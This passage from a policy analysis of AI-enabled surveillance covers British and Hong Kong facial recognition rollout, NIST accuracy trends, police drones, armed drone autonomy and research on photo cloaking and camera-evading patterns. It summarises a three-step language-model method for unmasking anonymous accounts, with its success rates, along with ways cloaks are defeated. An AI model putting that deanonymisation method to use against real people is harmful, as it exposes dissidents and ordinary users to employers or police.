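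A count of false alerts leaves out unnecessary stops in which the software was right. For example, someone on a watchlist because of a court order may be obeying it. The 37 arrests for breached conditions would be easier to judge alongside the number of people officers checked and found to be complying.

Bias can come from the software or from where the police put the cameras. A higher threshold can reduce bias from the software, as the Corsight tests suggested, but it doesn't change where the cameras are. Campaigners asked why the force had picked Croydon, where 22.6% of residents are Black, compared with 13.5% across London, according to Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026). If passers-by had the same ethnic mix as residents, and Croydon were the only site, a Black Londoner would be almost twice as likely to be scanned as other Londoners,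 even if the software were unbiased.

The force answered that Croydon was a crime hotspot and that local people supported the pilot. The Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new live facial recognition pilot in Croydon* quotes the borough's elected mayor supporting it. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports London-wide polling in which a majority had concerns, including about errors and racial bias. But people with concerns can still want the cameras, and many probably want both the arrests and stricter rules.

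Croydon may be able to have both the arrests and a law governing the cameras. The force says it makes a new watchlist no more than 24 hours before each operation, deletes it immediately afterwards, and uses the cameras only with officers present. A law requiring these three practices would not have prevented any of the 173 arrests. The Croydon results are a reasonable argument against Big Brother Watch's demand that the police stop using the cameras until Parliament has legislated, but they don't justify delaying the legislation.

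### If AI keeps improving as fast as in 2026

Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would still hold if AI progressed rapidly, because they designed it for that possibility. Better models would not give a government prisons, officers or a judge's approval. It would still need a workforce to stop and punish large numbers of people, at least until it has machines that can do the job.

Their claims about the step from method to product have held up less well. In 2025 they pointed out that a social media feed still needed perhaps a million lines of ordinary code around its AI model, and that better models had not removed this work. AI agents can now write much of this kind of code, including the software that would connect a city's cameras to its databases. Analysing messages and stored video is also mostly computation, so it could spread much faster than street patrols. Narayanan and Kapoor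 concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In an August 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*, a guide to their work, they argued that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, citing early evidence from two case studies.

Bostrom sees fast progress as making the danger more pressing, because AI that speeds up biology could also bring a black ball sooner. It would also make the freedom tag cheaper, but it would strengthen Buterin's objection even more. Bostrom's monitoring stations employ many people, some of whom might refuse to report a peaceful dissident or might tell a journalist what they had seen. Capable AI could replace nearly all of them, and the few people left in charge would then have the tag without the staff who might have restrained them. Targeted checks on laboratories and DNA orders do not carry this risk, and they are worthwhile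 however fast progress is.

Faster AI would change the police case least. Croydon had one false alert among 470,000 passers-by, so better software could hardly reduce the errors there, though it might find more people on the watchlist. The number of arrests would still depend on how many officers were nearby. Faster AI would mainly let the police learn more about everyone else who walked past.

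## How fast cameras, facial recognition and drones are being deployed

The time available to respond depends partly on how quickly surveillance is spreading. News reports often don't distinguish between a trial, an order for equipment and a network that already covers much of a city.

### Britain's vans and lamp posts

British police publish records of their live facial recognition deployments, so their figures are better than most. According to Liberty Investigates, they scanned nearly 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, and sent out vans at least 256 times, up from 63. Liberty Investigates later put the 2025 total at 8.6 million faces, more than three times the 2023 figure.

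A commuter who passes the same van in the morning and the evening counts as two scans. Even if every scan were of a different person, 8.6 million scans would cover only about one in seven residents of England and Wales, so most people probably did not pass one of these cameras in 2025.

South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests, or about one for every 3,500 scans. Other forces therefore probably did more than half of the total scanning. In Westminster, 34 deployments in 2025 scanned over a million faces and led to 147 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. That arrest rate is about half the London average, at one for every 7,000 scans or so.

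The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) describes a man whom a court had banned from using software that hid his internet history. The police put him on a watchlist to check whether he was obeying the ban, and the cameras picked him out in Lewisham 14 months later. Officers found that he had a private browsing app, and he went to prison. Of the ten people the system wrongly flagged that year, officers did not stop four and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each.

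In autumn 2026, police took live facial recognition vans to smaller cities and towns. Norwich police used the technology for the first time in November and scanned over 7,000 passers-by without a match, according to *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (Crow's Nest, 2026), a daily digest that summarised the Norwich Evening News. That month, police also used it in Brighton and Chatham and planned to use it in Bath.

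The Metropolitan Police get about seven alerts for every 10,000 faces scanned, so 7,000 passers-by in London would produce about five. If alerts came independently at that rate, a deployment of that size would produce none less than 1% of the time, so Norwich's result was more than bad luck. Either wanted people are rarer in Norwich or few people on the watchlist go there. As the technology spreads from the busiest crime hotspots to quieter towns, the police will probably have to scan more people for each arrest.

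The Home Office provided 10 more facial recognition vans for seven forces in August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK rolls out more live facial recognition*. In January 2026 it promised another 40, bringing the total to 50, enough for every force in England and Wales to have one. But Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that nobody outside the government knows which forces will get the new vans, or when. In 2024 the average deployment scanned about 18,000 faces. If all 50 vans went out on 100 days a year and scanned faces at that rate, they would scan 90 million a year, more than ten times the total for 2025. That depends mostly on whether forces can spare the officers.

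Fixed cameras could increase the number of faces scanned even faster. SC Media reported that, after the Croydon pilot, the Metropolitan Police decided to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Foot (2026) writes in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* that staff will monitor dozens of these cameras remotely and that the cameras will scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day. At 200,000 a day, they would scan as many faces in 43 days as all British forces combined scanned in 2025.

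The Met Police plan to start scanning shoppers on Oxford Street with cameras in December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). The digest calls these cameras permanent, whereas SC Media describes static cameras as temporary fittings on lamp posts and similar structures. How often the police switch them on matters more than whether they are permanent. The cameras in Croydon ran for only a small fraction of the time, and those in the West End will reach hundreds of thousands of people a day only if they run for much longer than that.

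In November 2026 London's Metropolitan Police began a six-month trial of handheld facial recognition, according to The Independent's report, summarised in Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026). The trial lets 100 officers use a phone to photograph suspects without their consent and compare the pictures with a million custody images. Those officers are roughly 0.3% of the force, but because the equipment is a phone, extending the scheme to every officer would take far less time than equipping a fleet of vans.

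Liberty Investigates reports that police run more than 25,000 retrospective facial recognition searches a month on the Police National Database, which it says holds over 19 million custody images. The picture police search with often comes from CCTV or social media.

### Hong Kong's single switch

Britain has expanded facial recognition gradually since 2016, adding a few vans and places at a time. Hong Kong's police launched a camera network, SmartView, in 2024, then activated facial recognition across it on 16 November 2026, according to Zhao (2026) in *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

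Reports differ on the number of cameras in Hong Kong. Nieuws.nl's *Hongkong voert AI-gezichtsherkenning in op straat* (2026), a Dutch report based on news agencies, says the city has installed about 5,000 since 2024. *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026), from the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, gives more than 10,000 for the first phase alone. The local figure is probably more reliable, because it appears alongside the police's own plan for the next phase. The agencies may have used an older number.

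The police intend to add 20,000 cameras a year and reach about 60,000 by 2028. Starting from 10,000 in November 2026, that pace would give them about 52,000 by the end of 2028, so they would need to install cameras slightly faster or have some of the second phase installed already. At 60,000, the city would have one police camera for every 125 residents.

Even the existing network could record more faces in a day than British police scanned live in the whole of 2025. If each of 10,000 cameras recorded only 1,000 passing faces a day, the total would be 10 million. The police would not necessarily identify all those people. A search needs an inspector's approval, according to Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026), and the force says it will keep personal data for no more than six months. But during that time, an officer with approval could search the footage for someone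 the police were not looking for when it was recorded.

A senior Hong Kong police officer told The Standard that the technology would add "thousands of eyes" to the force and save much of the work of reviewing footage. Officers still have to assess whatever the system flags. The police told Global Times that the network's purposes include safeguarding national security, which in Hong Kong can cover peaceful political opposition. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) adds that the software will monitor crowds and read licence plates. The police also plan to connect cameras in shopping malls, which would let the network grow without the police buying more cameras.

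### What is known about other countries

Worldwide counts usually start from the index that Steven Feldstein compiled for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2019. He found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance, and that 64 of those were using facial recognition. His index gives a good idea of how far the technology had spread by then, but it counts a country with one trial the same as a country with cameras on every corner, so it can't show how much surveillance has grown in countries already on the list.

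Sales figures, by contrast, are too broad to measure surveillance alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts the world market for face recognition at almost $9 billion in 2025 and cites a forecast of over $30 billion by 2034. That implies growth of about 14% a year, far slower than the growth in British police scanning. But the market includes banking apps and airport gates, and an estimated 131 million Americans choose to use face recognition every day, mostly to unlock a phone or open a banking app.

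About 10% of American police departments use face recognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which would be about 1,800 of the country's roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies. They mostly use it to search images after the event. In New York it led to 2,878 arrests in the first five years, or fewer than 600 a year. In London, which has about as many people, live cameras alone led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025.

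US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses face recognition to identify people and work out their immigration status. A wrong match could get an American citizen detained or deported. The scale is hard to establish from outside. According to Crow's Nest, Democrats in the House of Representatives demanded contract records in November 2026 from 12 companies that supply surveillance to ICE's parent department, which suggests that even members of Congress lack a clear picture. At the border, face recognition is mandatory for non-citizens, whose photographs the government keeps for 75 years, and optional for American citizens, whose photographs it deletes after 12 hours.

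The EU's AI Act restricts live facial recognition, but police in France can still search recorded footage on a large scale. In October 2026 they were using footage from 80,000 cameras, along with facial recognition and pictures from social media, to identify rioters, according to Crow's Nest, citing Biometric Update. That is more cameras than Hong Kong plans to have in 2028, though the police were not necessarily running facial recognition on footage from all of them.

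Police in Delhi have used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and other Indian forces have begun to combine it with tools such as drones. China has used the technology extensively against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Estimates of the number of cameras in China run into the hundreds of millions, but many of those cameras do not use face recognition. The Chinese authorities do not publish a count of face scans comparable to Britain's, which would be much more informative.

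### How much more accurate the software has become

The best long-run evidence on the accuracy of facial recognition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies send NIST their programs, and it tests them on millions of photographs the companies have never seen.

NIST counts misses in two ways. For an investigation, a program succeeds if it puts the right person at the top of its list, even if the resemblance is weak, because a detective will check. For automatic identification, the right person must also score above a threshold that keeps false matches rare. In its regular tests, NIST sets this threshold so that at most 0.3% of searches for people who are not in the database return a false match, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*.

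The 2013 and 2018 figures below come from NIST's own report, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018). The 2023 figure is from Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, the 2025 figure from the Federation of American Scientists, and the 2026 figure from the Japanese supplier NEC (2026). Each figure is for the best program, or close to it, on police mugshots or similar portraits.

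| Date | People in database | What counted as success | Searches that missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 1.6 million | Top of the list | 4.1% |
| June 2018 | 1.6 million | Top of the list | 0.23% |
| October 2013 | 1.6 million | Above threshold, 0.1% false matches | 9.7% |
| June 2018 | 1.6 million | Above threshold, 0.1% false matches | 1.6% |
| June 2018 | 12 million | Above threshold, 0.1% false matches | 10.7% |
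| February 2023 | 12 million | Above threshold, 0.3% false matches | 0.12% |
| 2025 | 1.6 million | Above threshold, 0.3% false matches | 0.05% |
| February 2026 | 12 million | Above threshold, 0.3% false matches | 0.06% |

The fall from 10.7% to 0.12% between 2018 and 2023 partly reflects a looser limit on false matches, though the software also improved greatly. Like-for-like comparisons are more reliable. From 2013 to 2018 the miss rate at the top of the list fell by a factor of 18, halving about every 13 months. Grother and colleagues call this an "industrial revolution" and attribute it to convolutional neural networks, which replaced the older methods. From 2020 to 2025 errors in identifying mugshots fell by a factor of five, halving about every 26 months. In the test with 12 million people, the latest halving took three years.

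Face recognition is improving more slowly on good photographs, largely because few errors are left. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of the face recognition company ROC, told a NIST conference that accuracy in comparing pairs of mugshots had barely changed in three years. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025) asks whether the remaining errors come from identical twins, poor pictures or mistakes in the test's labels.

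Progress on difficult pictures matters more for surveillance, and it has continued. Errors on faces turned more than 45 degrees from the camera fell by more than two thirds in three years, so turning away still helps people avoid recognition, but much less than it did. Several programs can now search 1.6 million front-facing photographs for a face pictured from the side and rank the right person first about 95% of the time. Twelve years earlier, in 2013, the best program managed about 96% when both pictures were taken from the front.

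Facial recognition still makes many errors when the pictures are poor. In tests compared by the Federation of American Scientists, the best mugshot program failed to match two mugshots of the same person about once in 500 attempts, but about once in 30 when one of the pictures came from a kiosk, where people often look down or away. Pictures from a surveillance camera on a dark street can be much worse. In 2020 American police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault he did not commit, after software matched him with a grainy picture of a man in a hood. He spent 17 months in jail. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, and most of the people arrested were Black.

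False match rates also differ greatly between groups. In one NIST test, the leading program of March 2025 matched two different West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons, and two different Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000. Klare told the Federation's researchers that in practice his company sees a difference of only about 1.5 times between racial groups. He has an interest in a low figure, but NIST's figures for such narrow groups are also noisy, and mislabelled photographs can inflate them.

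The number of mistakes can rise even as facial recognition becomes more accurate, if police scan many more faces. British police scanned 83% more faces in 2025 than the year before. If that growth continued and error rates halved every two years, the number of errors would still grow by about 30% a year.

### AI that reads footage, messages and posts

Newer AI can search video for footage that matches an ordinary description, such as "a man in a red jacket getting into a white van", so the police can look for someone without a picture of their face.

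Police plans for AI analysis of CCTV footage are less advanced than their use of facial recognition. Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, wants more of this analysis despite a tight budget, according to SC Media, but that is little evidence of how much footage the force analyses this way today.

Intelligence agencies appear to be further ahead. In March 2025 The Guardian and +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had built a language model from a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian conversations to answer questions about the people under surveillance. A month earlier OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to help write and promote a tool for monitoring posts about Chinese human rights protests in Western countries. The people behind the tool claimed to send its findings to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could not confirm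 this, but someone had at least tried to build and sell such a service.

Language models have also become much better at working out who wrote an anonymous post. In a 2026 paper, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. A language model reads an anonymous account's posts and extracts clues, such as a job, a city or a hobby.
2. The system turns the clues into an embedding and finds the most similar people among a large set of candidates.
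3. A language model compares the best candidates in detail, and either names one or declines to answer.

In the best result, the system found the right person for 68% of the accounts, and 90% of the matches it made were correct. The best older method found almost nobody at that level of reliability. At those rates, the system would put names to about 756 of 1,000 anonymous accounts, 680 correctly and 76 wrongly, and an employer or a secret police force might act on all of them.

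The experiments had to use accounts whose owners the researchers could verify, and these people may leave more clues than a careful dissident does. But ordinary users are rarely careful, and years of posts about work and the weather can reveal the 33 bits of information that identify a person. The method doesn't need private messages. Anyone with a commercial language model and a list of candidates could try something similar, so the gap between a government's tools and everyone else's is smaller here than usual.

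### Drones that answer emergency calls

Police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018. An operator launches a drone from a rooftop, and it streams live video while officers are on their way. Eight years later, many American forces are starting similar programmes, though they are at very different stages. The examples below come from Crow's Nest's summaries of local news in October and November 2026.

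| Place | Stage | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland, California | Proposal | Six drones on rooftops |
| Howard County, Maryland | Planned | Rooftop docking stations |
| Normal, Illinois | Pilot | Selected emergency calls |
| Anne Arundel County, Maryland | Pilot | Three drones |
| St. Louis, Missouri | In use | Footage kept for up to 30 days |
| Forsyth County | In use | A network covering 200 square miles |

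The Forsyth figure is the area the drones can fly over, which is much larger than the area they can watch at one time. A drone sees only the area around it, and its battery usually lasts well under an hour. St. Louis is a better guide to the speed of adoption. Most of the delay there came from getting permission, and the drones answered their first emergency call within hours of the programme's approval.

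These programmes send drones in response to calls for help, which limits what the drones film, though they also film whatever is on the way. The limit would weaken if police flew routine patrols or kept the video for later searches. Crow's Nest reports that police in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh opened a command centre in November 2026 that combines facial recognition and drones. This could mean that officers watch drone video next to the results of a face search, or that software searches the drone video itself. The second would be a much larger change, because the searches would not depend on fixed cameras.

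Drones remain far rarer than fixed cameras. American local governments have also been willing to refuse surveillance equipment. At least ten moved to restrict or drop Flock Safety's licence plate cameras between the summer and early November 2026, according to Crow's Nest.

### How autonomous armed drones are

In the war in Ukraine, automation of small attack drones has begun with the final approach to the target. A pilot usually flies the drone by watching its video through goggles, but near the target, jamming or the landscape often breaks the radio link and the drone misses. On newer drones, the pilot marks a target while the link still works, and an onboard computer then tracks the target and steers towards it.

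Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of successful drone attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% cuts the number of drones an army needs to hit one target from almost seven on average to between one and two, so the same number of pilots can hit about five times as many targets.

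A person still chooses the target in these attacks. Fully autonomous weapons, which find and select their own targets, are technically possible but seem to have remained uncommon. In 2021 a United Nations panel on Libya described the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a drone designed to attack without a data link to its operator. It had reportedly pursued retreating fighters in 2020. The panel did not establish that the drone had killed anyone while operating without that link.

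Guidance at the end of a drone's flight reduces the skill pilots need, but it does not yet let a small crew replace the many soldiers or police officers it takes to put down a protest. Software that let one operator direct hundreds of drones as they flew, searched and coordinated on their own would come much closer. Both armies in the war have a strong reason to develop it, because trained pilots are scarce and jamming is constant.

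### How drones are stopped, and who may do it

A defender has to detect a drone before stopping it. Each method of detection has a weakness:

- **Radar** works at long range and in the dark, but a small drone can look like a bird.
- **Radio receivers** pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot, and can sometimes locate both. They hear nothing from a drone that follows a stored route in silence or that trails a fibre-optic cable.
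- **Cameras** can confirm what the object is, but only in good visibility.
- **Microphones** recognise the sound of the motors over short distances, so covering a large area takes a great many of them.

Ukraine has shown that detecting drones by sound can work on a national scale. In 2024 an American general said the country had installed almost 10,000 acoustic sensors, at $400 to $500 each, to track incoming drones. The whole set would have cost about $5 million, roughly the price of a single advanced air defence missile.

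The simplest way to stop a drone is to jam its radio link, after which it usually lands, hovers or flies home. A defender can also transmit false satellite navigation signals, catch the drone in a net, ram it with another drone or shoot it down. Jamming is cheap and works against many drones at once, but it does little against a drone that steers itself or is controlled through a cable. In a city, jamming can also interrupt other people's communications, and a falling drone can injure someone.

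The law limits these methods much more than the technology does. In the United States, jamming a drone breaks the rules on radio interference, and shooting one down may be the federal crime of destroying an aircraft. For years Congress exempted only a few federal departments, including defence, justice and homeland security. In December 2025 it extended the exemption to state and local police who have completed federal training. The government also set aside $500 million in grants for counter-drone equipment, and the first half went mainly to states due to host matches in the 2026 football World Cup. As with Britain's vans, the grants are a measure of purchases, not of how many towns can detect a drone on an ordinary day.

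Britain also bans the unauthorised use of jammers, while the police can order a pilot to land a drone. Outside war zones, systems that can bring down drones mostly protect prisons, airports, military bases and large events.

Counter-drone systems can therefore protect a crowd from a terrorist or a foreign army, but they offer almost no protection from the government that operates them. A protester who jammed a police drone would be committing a crime in either country, and only the police would have a lawful way to stop the drone.

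## Whether protective tools still work when they arrive late

Protective tools could still help even if cameras spread faster, but how much they help depends partly on whether they can protect people whose photos and messages someone has already copied. Image cloaking is a well-studied example, and the results are discouraging.

### How a cloak works

A face search engine such as Clearview's compares a new picture, perhaps from a street camera, with stored embeddings of photos from the web. People can't edit the street camera's picture, so cloaking tools try to corrupt the stored embeddings by altering the photos people post.

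Neural networks are sensitive to changes that people barely notice. If x is a photo and g is the network that computes embeddings, a cloaking tool searches for a small change δ that moves g(x + δ) far from g(x). The tool limits how much any pixel may change, often to 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The embeddings of a person's cloaked photos are then far from those of their unaltered photos, so a new, unaltered photo of that person has an embedding closer to somebody else's.

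The user doesn't know which network the search company uses, so Fawkes and LowKey compute the change against publicly available networks and rely on it to fool others too. This often works, because a change that fools one network tends to fool others that were trained separately. Fawkes moves the embedding towards that of a decoy person. LowKey computes its changes against several networks at once, which makes them more likely to fool an unknown one.

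This kind of protection can look very strong in a single test. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) altered photos of the people they wanted to protect, then trained a recognition model on the altered photos. The model recognised those people 8% of the time, compared with 86% when the photos were unaltered. They suggested that social media companies could do this to all their users' photos, which would also protect people who have never heard of cloaking.

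### A game in which the user has to move first

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues objected that tests like this one stop after a single round. They described a game that repeats:

1. The user cloaks some new photos and posts them.
2. The company copies the photos and adds them to those from earlier rounds.
3. The company chooses any model it likes and tries to recognise the user in a new, unaltered picture.

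The user can switch to a better cloak in the fifth round, but can't change the photos posted in the first four. If the company then finds a model that defeats the first cloak, it can rely on the oldest photos and ignore the newer ones. For this reason the researchers rejected the idea of an arms race in which users keep up with better models by switching to better cloaks.

The user needs a single change δ that fools every network anyone will ever build. This is much stronger than the claim that for each network g there is some δ that fools it, which may well be true.

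A company can defeat cloaks in two ways. It can wait for better models, even without knowing that anyone is using cloaks. Or it can use the cloaking tool itself, since a tool for the general public has to be available to the company too. It can run celebrity photos through the tool and train its network to give the cloaked and original versions similar embeddings. Users can't adapt in the same way, because they have no access to the company's network and never find out whether their cloaks worked.

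A tool that added secret randomness for each user might make adapting harder. Nobody had built one by 2021, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues noted that it would still fail against a company that waited.

### The 2021 experiments

To test this, the researchers used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They ran each experiment 20 times, with a different celebrity as the user each time, and averaged the results. The company's database contained 70% of the user's pictures, all cloaked, and uncloaked pictures of everyone else. The remaining 30% of the user's pictures stood in for new pictures from a camera. The software gave each of these the name attached to the nearest embedding in the database.

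The cloaks worked quite well against an older network called WebFace. The software misidentified 55 to 77% of the cloaked users' new pictures, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people who had not cloaked anything. After the researchers retrained the same network on cloaked and original pictures of half the celebrities, the error rate for cloaked users fell to the same level as everyone else's.

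The company could also succeed by switching to a different network, even one whose designers had never heard of the cloaks.

| Tool | Released | Networks it fooled | Networks it failed to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | WebFace, its own target | All the others |
| LowKey | January 2021 | The standard face networks, including MagFace | An adapted version of CLIP |
| Fawkes 1.0 | April 2021 | Celeb1M, its own target (100% error), and several older networks | MagFace and the adapted CLIP |

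MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0, so the new cloak was already out of date when it was released. CLIP is a general network for images and text that OpenAI published in the same month as LowKey, and the researchers adapted it to faces themselves. LowKey raised the adapted network's error rate to 16%, about twice the usual rate, but that is still far too low for anyone to rely on the cloak.

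A longer experiment with ordinary objects instead of faces suggests that such changes gradually become less effective against newer networks. The researchers altered pictures to fool four networks that were available in 2015. On the original pictures, those networks included the right label among their top five guesses 93% of the time, and the changes reduced this to zero. By the same measure, a network from December 2015 scored 36% on the altered pictures, and one from October 2020 scored 86%, compared with 97% on the originals.

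Updating the cloak did not help people who had used the old one. When half of a user's photos had the Fawkes 0.3 cloak and half had the 1.0 cloak, Celeb1M's error rate was only 6%, compared with 100% when all the photos had the newer cloak. The software needs only one good match, and the older photos provided it. A single uncloaked photo also greatly weakened the protection. One picture posted by a friend, or one from before cloaking tools existed, could therefore undo years of cloaking.

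A company might hesitate to use a network that resists cloaks if it is less accurate for everybody else. The researchers therefore ran the most accurate network, MagFace, first and tried the resistant one only when MagFace found no close match. They set the cut-off so that fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures needed both. The combined system was at least as accurate on ordinary pictures as MagFace alone.

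They also trained a detector on photos of 25 people and tested it on photos of 20 others. It found 99.8% of the cloaked photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked. They warned that the police might take an interest in people who use such tools. But the test contained equal numbers of cloaked and ordinary photos, and a much smaller share of flagged photos would be cloaked on the open web. If 1 photo in 10,000 were cloaked, then among a million photos the detector would find nearly all of the 100 cloaked ones and wrongly flag about 2,000 others, so only about 5% of the flagged photos would be cloaked. These errors would matter little to a company that discards the flagged photos and keeps the rest, but the police would have to look for people with many flagged photos.

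Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledged several limits. Their pictures came from tidy research collections, and only one person at a time used a cloak, which may have made the company's task easier than it would be in practice. Other choices favoured the user, who never forgot to cloak a photo. The faces were already cropped and aligned, so the cloak did not have to survive any processing a company does before analysing photos. The software also had only one guess, whereas a detective might accept a list of 50 candidates. A second collection, with pictures of 150 celebrities, gave similar results.

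The main argument does not depend on these details, because none of them changes who moves last. The experiments are less informative about how long a cloak lasts in practice, which depends on how often companies update their models. A small company that never updates its model might be fooled for years.

### What researchers have found since

The more recent *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a tracker can get around cloaking without a better network or special training. The tracker starts with one cloaked photo of the target and searches a collection of new, unaltered pictures. In a preliminary test on one celebrity, the first search found only 9.37% of that person's pictures when the starting photo was cloaked with LowKey. The tracker then added those pictures to the database and searched again. Because unaltered pictures of the same person resemble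 each other, each round found more, eventually reaching 98.69%. With Fawkes, the share rose from about 39% to 98.87%.

The first match therefore matters most. If each new picture independently has a 9.37% chance of matching the cloaked photo, the chance that at least one of 20 pictures matches is 1 − 0.9063²⁰, or about 86%. A commuter could pass 20 cameras in a week. However, a tracker who adds a stranger's face by mistake will then find more pictures of that stranger. Fan and colleagues found that such mistakes had little effect, but they were searching among a few hundred celebrities. The method would be riskier in a large city, which contains many more lookalikes.

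Other cloaks are meant to stop anyone from identifying the person in the posted photo itself. They had a related weakness: each tool left similar traces in all of a person's photos, so a tracker who found a few could use them to find the rest. Fan and colleagues built a tool that uses a different decoy for each photo and avoids repeating earlier patterns. It raised the protection rate against their own tracker by more than 40%, but the photos still cannot change after their owner posts them.

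Cloaks have also become easier to use. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) presents FaceCloak, a tool that needs only one photo of the user. An AI model generates eight artificial pictures of the same person, and the tool computes one mask that works on all of them. The user can add this mask to any photo almost instantly. In tests on two collections of faces, the masked photos escaped identification 81 to 88% of the time on average.

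Those tests used networks designed in 2021 or earlier, and ordinary edits such as blurring and compression. Using a single mask for every photo may also be a weakness, because someone who obtains one photo both with and without the mask could subtract one from the other and try removing the difference from all the user's other photos. Yahn and colleagues say that FaceCloak is not a complete solution.

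AI tools that clean up or redraw pictures also threaten cloaks. Much of the recent evidence comes from work on a related problem, protecting portraits from image generators that produce fake pictures of the person. *Fragile by Design* (2025) found that after ordinary filtering or an AI clean-up, a generator could reproduce the face the protection was supposed to hide. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) reached a similar result by treating the face and the background differently, and warned that testing one edit at a time can greatly overestimate protection.

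*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (November 2026) presents a method that cut the score for how closely a generated face resembles the real one from 0.406 to 0.070, well below the scores of older methods. It also survived light edits better. But no method kept its protection against noisy upscaling, which adds noise to the picture and then has an AI model redraw it in higher resolution.

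Some evidence, however, suggests that protection can withstand attempts to remove it. *AEGIS* (2025) protects three-dimensional models of faces and tested that protection against 49 different edits meant to undo it. Two AI restoration tools never recovered the person's identity. A version that altered the faces less was more vulnerable, and 15% of them were recognised after the harshest clean-up. The restoration tools were general-purpose, though, and an opponent could train one specifically to undo AEGIS. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) prepares for this by training its cloak against a simulated restoration tool. This is sensible, but the simulation can only include kinds of attack that its designers have thought of.

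Zhang, Chen and colleagues surveyed protective changes to images, including cloaks, in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (August 2026). They found that most tests assume an opponent who adapts weakly or not at all. They want researchers to stop promising absolute prevention and instead measure how much harder a protective change makes the opponent's task. That added difficulty is probably the best case for cloaks, since a stalker is unlikely to train a neural network. But the stalker may not need to, because a single upgrade to a public face search engine's model benefits all of its customers.

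Zhang and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about the approach as a whole, because networks have remained vulnerable to tiny changes in images through a decade of new designs. They expect this to continue for as long as developers train networks the way they do now. They may be right, in which case people will always be able to make a new cloak against the latest network. A new cloak would protect someone who is about to post a first photo, at least for a while, but not anyone whose photos a company copied years ago.

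### Glasses, patterned clothes and patterned cars

Evasion reverses the order, because the police choose their software first and the person then decides what to wear. In 2016 researchers showed that printed glasses could fool a facial recognition system. If the police upgrade their software, the person can try a different pattern the next day. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that this order favours the person.

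The advantage is smaller in practice, because someone in the street usually can't test a disguise on the police's software before using it. The disguise also has to work in poor light and from several angles, and it has to be something a person can wear or drive.

Recent tests with cars show how demanding this last condition is. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that the researcher did this in August 2026 to confuse Flock Safety's number plate cameras. Tsui's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) explains that the patterns Bill Swearingen designs for clothes and cars can hinder some surveillance algorithms. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) compared such a car to a blindfold. In early November, Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026) linked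 to a report of a test in Las Vegas in which a patterned car fooled Flock's plate readers, but only with its windows covered.

The pattern defeated the cameras but obstructed the driver's view. Someone may well find a pattern that leaves the windows clear, and because drivers can change the wrap at any time, finding it late would be just as useful to them as finding it early. The government can respond by changing the law instead of the software. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025) warned that drivers in Florida could go to jail for using a sticker that confuses plate readers, even though the sticker was legal.

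Evasion also loses its main advantage when the operator keeps the footage. A mask that defeats this year's software must also defeat next year's if the police can search the video again. A patterned scarf worn to hide from a camera then has the same weakness as a cloaked photo. Recognition of faces seen from the side has improved so much since 2013 that old footage of people looking away from the camera may now be searchable, although it was of little use at the time.

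How long the police keep video therefore matters a great deal, because a disguise has to withstand whatever software exists before the footage is deleted. Hong Kong's police say they will delete footage after six months, but if they kept it indefinitely, a disguise would also have to withstand anything invented later.

### Messages recorded now and read later

The same is true of encryption. An intelligence agency can record messages that it can't read and store them until someone breaks the cipher. The sender can switch to a stronger cipher for new messages, but can't re-encrypt the copies the agency already has.

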